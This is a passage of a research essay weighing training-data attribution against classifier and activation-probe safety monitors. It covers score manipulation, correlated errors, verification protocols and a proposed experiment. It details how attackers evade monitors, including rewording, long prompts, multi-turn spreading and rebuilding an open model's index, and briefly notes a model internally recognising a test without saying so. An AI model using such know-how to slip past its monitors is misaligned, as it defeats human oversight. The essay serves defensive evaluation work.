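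As a defence, the operator could have another model restate each answer in plain language, then compute influence on the restatement. This would remove much of the variation in wording, but it would add delay and could introduce errors. The score would also be for the restatement, which may depend on different training data from the original answer.

### Suppliers and developers who change the scores

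People who supply training data or train the model can also manipulate attribution scores. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) showed that a supplier paid according to these scores could raise its share of the payments by making only small changes to real data. The increase ranged from nearly twofold to more than sixfold. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) showed that whoever trains a simple image classifier could move a chosen example to the top of the influence ranking in 64% to 88% of cases, while losing at most 3 percentage points of accuracy.

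Both studies mainly tried to raise scores, whereas someone evading a safety check would want to lower the score of a dangerous cluster. Raising other scores could also hide that cluster if the check used rankings or each cluster's share of the total influence. It would not hide the cluster from a check with a fixed threshold for that cluster alone, but it could cause enough false alarms to make the operator ignore the check.

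This manipulation has limits. Yadav and colleagues proved that for some training examples, no model can produce the desired score. When Hammoudeh and Lowd tested an attacker who knew about the defence, hiding the planted images from detection also made them much less effective. But a supplier might not need to change any scores if the harmful data looked so ordinary that nobody labelled it harmful, as in the experiments on traits inherited from a teacher model.

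The study by Yadav and colleagues matters most when an outsider relies on the developer's own attribution results. They argue that an auditor who can submit test examples could detect invented scores, but would need access to the training process or its logs to detect a manipulated model. Schoenegger and Roth warn that because attribution methods disagree, someone acting in bad faith could choose the one that supports their preferred claim. An auditor could prevent this by committing to a method before seeing any results.

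### Keeping the index private

Supporters of attribution could reply that an attacker cannot easily evade a check without seeing it. The operator can keep the stored gradients, cluster labels and threshold private. A supplier of training data also gets feedback slowly, since new data has no effect until the next training run.

This secrecy would help, but in experiments by Wang and colleagues, the supplier could not see the rest of the training set, the model's parameters or the attribution scores. One of their two methods needed only the model's predictions. Wang and colleagues assumed that most of the training data would stay the same between versions of the model, which is realistic for many products. Their experiments were much smaller than the training of a commercial language model, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

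Users get faster feedback because they can see whether the operator blocked an answer. If one rewording in 20 got past the check and the attempts were independent, 14 attempts would give a better than even chance of success. The operator could suspend accounts after several blocked answers. It could also send suspicious answers to a reviewer without blocking them, which would reveal less about the check but would let the user read them.

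Keeping the index private offers the least protection for open models. Anyone can compute gradients for a model whose parameters are public, and for models such as OLMo the training data is public too, so an attacker could rebuild much of the index. For a closed model, an attacker would have to practise on a substitute model. This might give some guidance, since Paulo and colleagues found that influence scores from one model were partly useful for filtering another model's data, but no published study appears to have measured how well evasion would transfer between gradient indexes.

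## How classifier-based monitors perform

An attribution check has to improve on the monitors operators already have. One recent classifier system flags about one request in 2,000 on real traffic, adds little computation and can stop an answer while the model is still generating it.

### How the main kinds of monitor work

Guard models such as Llama Guard 3 are separate language models that classify a prompt, a finished answer or both. An operator can use one without access to the protected model's internals, but has to process all the text a second time.

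Anthropic trains its classifiers from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which it calls a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for chemical weapons, in which the list permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes prompts and answers for each category, and the researchers add translations, paraphrases and attempted jailbreaks. They then fine-tune a language model to distinguish permitted from forbidden content. To cover a new danger, they edit the list and generate new training data.

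A streaming classifier produces a new score after each token, so the operator can stop an answer partway through. Classifiers trained only on finished answers do this badly. Li, Sheng and colleagues, in *From Judgment to Interference*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on complete answers. It wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless answers when applied to the complete text, and 36.8% when applied token by token.

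Training on partial answers requires a way to label them. Suppose two conversations begin identically but only one turns harmful. If every token gets the label of its whole conversation, the classifier learns to give the shared opening a 50% chance of being harmful, even though nothing in it is harmful. Li and colleagues labelled individual tokens instead. They had a language model mark the harmful sentences, then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful. Their Streaming Content Monitor stops an answer once it has scored a set number of tokens as harmful. They chose that number, between 1 and 10, by testing.

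An activation probe needs far less computation than a separate classifier, especially a linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

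Training averages the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token doesn't stop an answer. If positive scores mean harm, one token at +8 among fifteen at −2 gives an average of about −1.4, and the answer continues. Training also gives the most weight to the positions that the probe scores as most harmful, so a low score on the harmless opening of a harmful conversation adds almost nothing to the loss.

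### Harmful outputs that get through

Researchers often report an attack success rate, the share of all attempts that produce a harmful answer. This rate is lower than the miss rate when the model itself refuses some attempts. Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical-weapons classifiers on jailbreak attempts kept out of the training data. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to less than 5%, so they missed at most about 6% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

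Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, methods that get a model to answer most questions in a dangerous field. They found none in roughly 4,700 hours of attacking an early prototype, but that prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

Later systems are far more practical. The table compares four that Cunningham and colleagues built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Outsiders tried to get answers to eight dangerous questions. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

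| System | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Added compute, relative to the first system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that scores the answer together with its prompt | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious exchanges | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
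| Probe first, probe and classifier combined for suspicious exchanges | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Scoring an answer together with its prompt helps because some harmful answers look harmless on their own. The last system in the table is the production version, which protects Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its probe scores all exchanges and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier. The final score for those is a weighted average of the probe's score and the classifier's.

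Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the production version in 1,736 hours, but the counts are too small to show that it is more robust than the two systems above it in the table. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. That is not surprising even if the production version is only as robust as the two-classifier cascade, since they would then have found about 1.7 on average. Participants in the paid program found no universal jailbreak for that cascade either, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

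In tests by Li and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 missed 17.3% of harmful answers, while the 7-billion-parameter version of their own monitor missed 2.8%. Their monitor had an advantage because they had trained it on other examples from the same dataset. Llama Guard 3 dates from 2024, and newer guard models may do better.

Google DeepMind's results show how much a monitor's performance can depend on the kind of text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They compared a linear probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt with a probe that averages scores within ten-token windows and takes the highest average. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash itself as a monitor, instructing it to classify each prompt.

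| Test prompts | Simple probe | Window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary, short | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary, very long | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Cybersecurity questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Cybersecurity conversations | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
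| Spread over a conversation | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Rewritten by another model to hide the request | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe missed nearly all attacks in very long prompts because averaging diluted them. A harmful request of 100 tokens makes up about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt. The window probe fixed this problem without training on long prompts, but it still missed a quarter of the attacks spread over a conversation. Google drew on these findings for the probes it now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini, but it has not published error rates for those probes.

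### Harmless text that monitors flag

The production version of Anthropic's system flagged 0.05% of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a December 2025 shadow deployment, which scored real traffic without acting on the results. At that rate, it would flag 500 of a million answers a day, compared with about 10,000 for the hypothetical attribution check and 100,000 for GradSafe. The comparison somewhat favors Anthropic's system, which covers only a few kinds of weapon, because a monitor for every kind of harm would flag more.

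Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38 percentage points that the 2025 classifiers added to refusals. But their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of that improvement did not come from the new design.

False alarms mainly affect people who work in sensitive fields. The window probe flagged harmless cybersecurity questions about ten times as often as ordinary short prompts. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more for chemistry questions than for traffic in general, and Anthropic's probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the company's separate classifiers did. Classifiers therefore have trouble when harmless and harmful text share a topic, as an attribution check would, but developers can train a classifier directly on harmless examples from that topic.

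The Streaming Content Monitor and Llama Guard 3 each flagged 2.3% of harmless answers. That would be too many for a large service. However, the test was harder than ordinary traffic because more than a third of the harmless answers in the dataset were responses to harmful prompts. OpenAI's moderation service flagged only 0.06% of the harmless answers in the same test, but it missed 47.5% of the harmful ones.

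### Computation and delay

The 2025 Constitutional Classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The production version needs 3.5% of the extra computation of the older design, so it would add less than 1% if the older design's overhead was about the same in both studies. Anthropic has not published the delay in seconds, but its classifiers score the answer as the model generates it, so users don't have to wait for a separate check at the end. During the prototype's test, an error in the software around the classifier let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

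Google DeepMind's probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as monitoring with Gemini. Kramár and colleagues got the lowest error by relying on the window probe when its score was clearly high or low and sending the remaining 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, the margins of error were wide. They did not report delays or test the probes on model outputs.

The Streaming Content Monitor adds a delay of one token, because it scores each token while the model generates the next. The 7-billion-parameter version took 1.22 milliseconds to score a token, and a model of the same size took 1.25 milliseconds to generate one. Running a monitor as large as the protected model would therefore nearly double the computation. On average, the monitor made its decision after 18% of a harmful answer, or 90 tokens of a 500-token answer, so the user may still see some harmful text.

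A pooled attribution score for a whole answer, by contrast, is available only after the last token. This delay is a bigger problem when the model works as an agent because, as Sheta and colleagues point out, a single response can run code or contact other systems before any check on it has finished.

### Known weaknesses

A classifier detects the harms that its developers chose to cover. Anthropic's production system covers certain weapons, and Google DeepMind's published tests cover only cyberattacks. Developers can add a category more easily by writing a new constitution, but they first have to think of the category. A model that quietly recommends one company's products because somebody planted examples in its training data would fall outside both of these categories.

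Real traffic can also differ from the data that developers use to set thresholds. One of Google DeepMind's experimental probes, which relied on the highest-scoring tokens in a prompt, flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts but 82% of ordinary long ones. The long prompts were coding requests with large amounts of code attached, which gave the probe many more chances to find a misleading token. Training on long prompts helps, but it raised the training cost 22-fold.

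Unfamiliar phrasing is harder to fix. The window probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks but 42.5% of requests that another model had rewritten. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the monitor. Innocent-sounding rewording was also one of the two most common strategies in the strongest attacks on Anthropic's prototype. Llama Guard 3 ranked multi-turn attacks no better than chance when it received only the user's messages.

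Months of human testing may also be weaker evidence of robustness than they once were. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system for finding jailbreaks. Between April and September 2026, the company compared this system with paid human testers of its biological-weapons classifiers. The system did better in 23 of 24 tests and found weaknesses within 48 hours, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests*. Developers can use such a system to improve their classifiers, but attackers could also build one.

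Text-only monitors also have trouble detecting misbehavior by the model itself, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as a reason to develop monitors that inspect activations.

One such tool is the natural language autoencoder, introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). It consists of two language models. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation, but training does not directly require the description to be true. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model's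 activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### What attribution could add

The table compares the main kinds of classifier with similarity tracing, pooled influence scores for clusters and separate influence scores for documents.

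| Method | What it needs | What it detects | Delay | Evidence in live use | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier | Labelled examples and a second model | Harms on the developer's list | One token for the Streaming Content Monitor; no published figure for Anthropic's | With a probe, flagged 0.05% of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic; miss rate not measured | Unlisted harms and unfamiliar phrasing |
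| Activation probe | Labelled examples and access to activations | Harms on the developer's list | No published measurement | In use on Gemini; no published error rates | Text unlike its training data |
| Similarity tracing | Searchable index of training text | Resemblance to training text | 4.46 seconds per answer for OLMoTrace, before final ranking | OLMoTrace shows users matching text; not measured as a safety check | Rewording, for exact matching; resemblance does not establish cause or harm |
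| Cluster influence | Gradients and labelled training clusters | Dependence on a labelled cluster | Not measured; plausibly under a second after the answer ends | None | Harmless answers that depend on the same cluster |
| Per-document influence | Gradients for every training document | Dependence on particular documents | About 80 minutes for four outputs, with LoGra on a billion tokens and one GPU | None as a safety check | Knowledge spread over many documents |

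Classifiers and probes are much faster than attribution and have far more evidence from live use. Attribution's clearest advantage is that it can identify a source. When a classifier flags an answer, the operator can block it, but the model can still produce another like it. If attribution points to a group of training documents, someone can read them, decide whether the alarm makes sense, and remove them before the next training run. Goodfire's researchers did this with OLMo 2, although they started from a behaviour they had already found and didn't need to check every live output.

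Attribution could also detect planted data without needing a predefined category for the harm. Each planted product recommendation might look normal to a classifier, but its influence scores could be unusually concentrated. Hammoudeh and Lowd's detector works on this principle, although they tested it only on small classifiers.

Two other candidates for this role don't need the training data. The backdoor detector by Lyons Keenan and colleagues needs trusted examples instead. In a test of automated auditing, AI agents equipped with natural language autoencoders could sometimes work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Neither method identifies the documents responsible, so an operator who wanted to remove the cause would still have to trace it.

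## What independence means and whether attribution would have it

The sixth premise, independence, is that an attribution check and the monitors already in use make unrelated errors. Discussions of AI oversight also use the word in other senses, so it helps to keep three meanings apart:

- Independent errors: one monitor's misses say nothing about whether another monitor will miss the same output.
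- Independent evidence: one monitor uses a signal or a source of data that the other does not.
- Independent operators: someone other than the developer can run the check or verify its results.

A check can have one kind of independence without the others. Two companies might run classifiers trained on the same examples, in which case the operators are independent but the evidence is not. Two monitors that use different evidence can still miss the same outputs. The premise requires independent errors, which different evidence gives us reason to expect but does not guarantee.

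### How often two monitors miss the same output

Suppose two monitors each miss a share m of harmful outputs, and r is the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

m² + r m(1 − m)

The term m² is the share of harmful outputs that both monitors would miss if their misses were uncorrelated, and the other term is the effect of the correlation. If each monitor misses 10% of harmful outputs, both miss 1% when r is 0 and 5.5% when r is 0.5.

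*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) gives the general formula for the chance that two monitors with different miss rates, m₁ and m₂, both miss a harmful answer: m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)). The table applies it to a service with 100 harmful answers a day and a first monitor that misses 10 of them.

| Second monitor | Its miss rate | Correlation with the first | Missed by both | Extra answers caught |
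|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong but correlated | 10% | 0.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Weak but independent | 40% | 0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Weak and correlated | 40% | 0.4 | 9.9 | 0.1 |

The weak independent monitor adds more than the strong correlated one, and would do as well even if it missed up to 55% of harmful answers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) similarly argues that researchers should often prefer safety techniques with unusual failures to more reliable techniques that fail together. But even a modest correlation can remove a weak monitor's benefit. If the monitor misses 40% of harmful answers, a correlation of about 0.41 between its misses and the first monitor's means that it misses everything the first monitor misses.

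Low correlation between monitors can also increase false alarms, because their false positives overlap less. Two monitors that each flag 1% of harmless answers will together flag 1% if they always flag the same ones, but 1.99% if their false positives are independent. On a service with a million answers a day, the weak independent monitor would catch six more harmful answers and add about 9,900 false alarms. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the safeguards they tested rejected many of the same harmless prompts, but that running them all together blocked more harmless prompts than the separate results predicted.

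Two monitors with no parts in common can still make correlated errors, because some outputs are harder for both to judge. Suppose 80% of harmful outputs are easy and each monitor misses 2.5% of them, while 20% are hard and each monitor misses 40% of those. Each monitor then misses 10% overall. Even if their mistakes are unrelated within each group, both monitors miss the same 3.25% of all harmful outputs, a correlation of 0.25 between their errors.

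### Correlated errors in software and language models

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. One way to make software more reliable is to have separate teams write the same program and use the output most versions agree on. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and in 1984 the researchers ran all of them on a million more.

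The programs were very reliable, and 23 of them were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, while Knight and Leveson's test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced about 126. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the shared faults they analysed occurred at both universities. For example, more than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to this one application. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

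Language models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and warns that it weakens oversight of models by other models. Neither result gives a value of r for safety monitors, because a monitor usually chooses between two verdicts, only one of which can be wrong.

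In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, k judges with average error correlation r are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. The nine judges are therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more with the same average correlation would never bring the total above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never have happened if their errors had been independent.

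That test counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some shared "errors" may be on questions where people also disagree. Kohli found that such questions explained only a small part of the panel's poor accuracy. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten other judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not remove the shared errors.

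These studies tested models as judges of text, but an attribution check would work differently. Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment is more relevant because it included several kinds of safeguard, such as classifiers, activation probes and simple text statistics. They attacked each safeguard separately and compared which harmful requests got through. As a baseline, they used how often two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model succeeded on the same requests. No pair of safeguards had clearly more overlap in its failures than this baseline. Much of the overlap arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others. This suggests that even a very different check would share some misses with a classifier.

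Evidence also suggests that using a different signal helps. Cunningham and colleagues compared an activation probe with two classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from attempted jailbreaks of Anthropic's models. The probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than the smaller classifier's did. Combining the larger classifier with the probe also blocked more attacks than combining it with the smaller classifier. The probe had learned from another classifier's labels, so shared labels do not have to produce identical errors. However, the researchers measured the correlation between scores, not misses, and chose the weights for each combination on the same exchanges they used to test it.

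### What attribution shares with existing monitors

Using a separate model for a safety check does not guarantee independent evidence. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) points out that a check built on a large general-purpose model may share training data and design choices with the system it monitors. An attribution check would overlap with classifiers and probes in similar ways.

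The most obvious link between attribution and the live monitor is the labels. Nobody can read billions of training documents, so a classifier would probably decide which ones belong in a harmful cluster. Random labelling errors would do little damage because the cluster's score pools the gradients of many documents, and missing a random tenth of them would hardly change the direction of the pooled gradient. Systematic errors are more serious because a classifier that fails to recognise instructions presented as fiction could leave such documents out of the cluster and also miss a live answer in the same style. The developer can reduce this problem by labelling the documents with a slower, more accurate model than the live monitor and by having people review samples.

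Attribution and activation probes also both depend on the model itself. The gradient used for attribution is computed partly from the activations that a probe uses, so a prompt that changes them enough to fool the probe will also change the gradient, although it may not lower the attribution score. The GradSafe results suggest that some gradient signals also depend on the safety training that a jailbreak tries to defeat.

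Both kinds of monitor may also fail on harms that nobody anticipated. A developer who has not thought of a danger will neither train a classifier to detect it nor label a cluster for it. An alarm for unusually concentrated influence is the exception because it needs no labels.

Attribution can use a record of what the model learned from, which a text classifier lacks. It also does not need to judge whether an answer's text is harmful, so it might catch planted behaviour that looks normal. In the tagging experiment by Mo and colleagues, a model's learned tags stayed accurate even on single-letter answers, which gives some support to the idea that models hold information about sources that is missing from the text.

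For a labelled cluster, however, the operator uses the training record only to compute the weights in advance. After that, the only new information is the prompt and the answer, which a text classifier can also use. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested AI monitors that approve payments and found that those relying on the same source of information wrongly approved fraud together, whichever model family they came from. An attacker who disguises a prompt and its answer likewise changes the input to both the classifier and the attribution check. The two may still make different errors because their weights differ, but their evidence is only partly independent.

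### Who can run or verify the check

In terms of access, attribution is less independent of the developer than the monitors it would supplement. Anyone can run a guard model on a chat service's answers without access to the model that produced them. Computing an output's gradient, however, requires the model's parameters, and computing influence requires the training data or gradients stored from it. Methods that follow the course of training, such as Hammoudeh and Lowd's, also require checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

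Developers rarely share all of this, with exceptions such as OLMo. Publishing training data can help competitors, reveal private information and expose a company to lawsuits over how it collected the data. A developer could instead return only the scores for each cluster, but outsiders would then have to trust those scores, and Yadav and colleagues showed that a developer can manipulate them.

*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) offers a way to verify attribution scores with less computation than it takes to produce them. The method applies to scores that predict what a model would output if it were trained on different subsets of the data. Each training example has a fixed score, and the prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the examples in it minus the sum of the scores of those left out. The error of a set of scores is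 the average squared difference between predicted and actual outputs over random subsets.

Measuring that error is not enough to detect cheating. Suppose a developer pays data suppliers according to their scores and halves every score to save money. A verifier might measure an error of 0.22 without knowing that honest scores would have reached 0.022. The protocol therefore compares the developer's scores with the best possible ones:

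1. The verifier chooses many random subsets of the training data, with a random seed for each, and sends them to the developer. The verifier secretly selects some of these subsets for checking.
2. The developer trains a model on every subset, then sends back all the trained models and the attribution scores.
3. The verifier repeats the training for the secretly selected subsets and rejects the scores if any result differs.
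4. The verifier trains more models on fresh subsets to measure the error of the developer's scores. Using the developer's models, the verifier also estimates the lowest error that any scores could achieve, and accepts the scores if the two errors are close.

The verifier can estimate the lowest possible error without knowing the best scores. Some of the subsets come in pairs that overlap to different degrees, with one model trained on each subset. If every example had a fixed effect on the output, the average product of the two models' outputs would change linearly with the overlap. Interactions between examples make this relationship curved, and the amount of curvature shows how much of the output no set of fixed scores can predict.

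If both sides follow the protocol, the verifier almost certainly accepts scores that are close to the best possible. If the developer cheats, even with unlimited computing power, the verifier either rejects the scores or still gets scores close to the best possible, except with a small probability chosen in advance. A developer who falsifies many of the models will probably fail a spot check, and Karchmer and colleagues proved that a few false models cannot distort the estimate much.

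The number of models the verifier must train grows with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted gap between the two errors, and does not depend on the number of training examples. For a gap of 0.1, the verifier needs on the order of 100 training runs, though constant factors could make the number much larger. The number of runs the developer must do grows with 1/ε³, which is on the order of 1,000 for the same gap. Checking scores for many outputs at once adds relatively few runs. This much training is feasible for small models and perhaps for fine-tuning, but not for pretraining a large language model, where even one extra run is a major expense.

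The guarantee also assumes that the verifier has the same training data, model design and training procedure as the developer, so the protocol does not solve the problem of access. Because the protocol takes the training data as given, it would not reveal that the developer had left out incriminating documents. The guarantee also requires that repeated training runs give nearly the same result and that the measured output stay within fixed limits. The loss on an answer has no upper limit, so a safety check would need to cap it or use another measure.

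Even the best fixed scores can be poor if documents interact strongly, as they do when several contain the same recipe. An honest developer who uses an approximate method such as influence functions could also fail the test, because the scores may be too far from the best ones. The protocol also verifies only the scores, not whether the clusters have the right labels or the alarm threshold is sensible.

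### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have measured how many of a classifier's misses an attribution check would catch at a matched false positive rate. We cannot calculate this number from separate accuracy figures for the two monitors, even on the same test set, because it depends on which outputs each one missed.

An open model with public training data, such as OLMo, would make the experiment possible. Researchers would first choose the attribution method, the labelled clusters and the thresholds, using data kept separate from the test set. They would then run every monitor on the same outputs. The harmful outputs should include some that come from pretraining knowledge, some from planted behaviour and some from content supplied in the prompt. People should judge which outputs are harmful, since a classifier's labels would hide its own misses. The harmless outputs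 should come from real traffic and include enough answers about dangerous subjects to show whether attribution detects harm or only the topic.

Adding any monitor gives a system more chances to raise an alarm, so the comparison must hold the total number of false alarms constant. Suppose the classifier alone flags 0.05% of harmless outputs, and adding attribution raises this to 0.1%. Researchers should compare that combination with these alternatives, each also set to flag 0.1%:

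| System | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| The same classifier with a lower threshold | Whether attribution is a better use of the extra false alarms |
| The classifier and an activation probe | Whether attribution adds more than a much faster check |
| The classifier and a gradient check built from similar texts that the model never trained on | Whether the training record matters, or only resemblance to harmful text |

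If gradients from toxicology texts outside the training data worked as well as gradients from those in it, the check would be detecting a kind of text rather than dependence on particular training data.

The main result would be the share of the classifier's misses that attribution catches. Comparing this with the share of all harmful outputs that attribution catches would show whether the two monitors' errors are independent. For example, if attribution caught 60% of all harmful outputs but only 20% of those the classifier missed, the two would tend to miss the same outputs. If the classifier missed 10% of harmful outputs, the correlation between their misses would be about 0.27.

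The experiment would need to be large, because a good classifier misses few harmful outputs. A classifier that missed 5% of 2,000 harmful outputs would leave 100 misses to study. If attribution caught 20 of those, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate would run from about 13% to 29%. Measuring a false positive rate of 0.05% would take about 100,000 harmless outputs, which would produce about 50 false alarms.

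Researchers should then repeat the test with attackers who try to defeat the whole system. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that measuring safeguards separately tended to underestimate how often attacks got through when the safeguards ran together. Attribution might catch many of the harmful outputs that a classifier misses in ordinary use but add little protection against an attacker who adapts to both.
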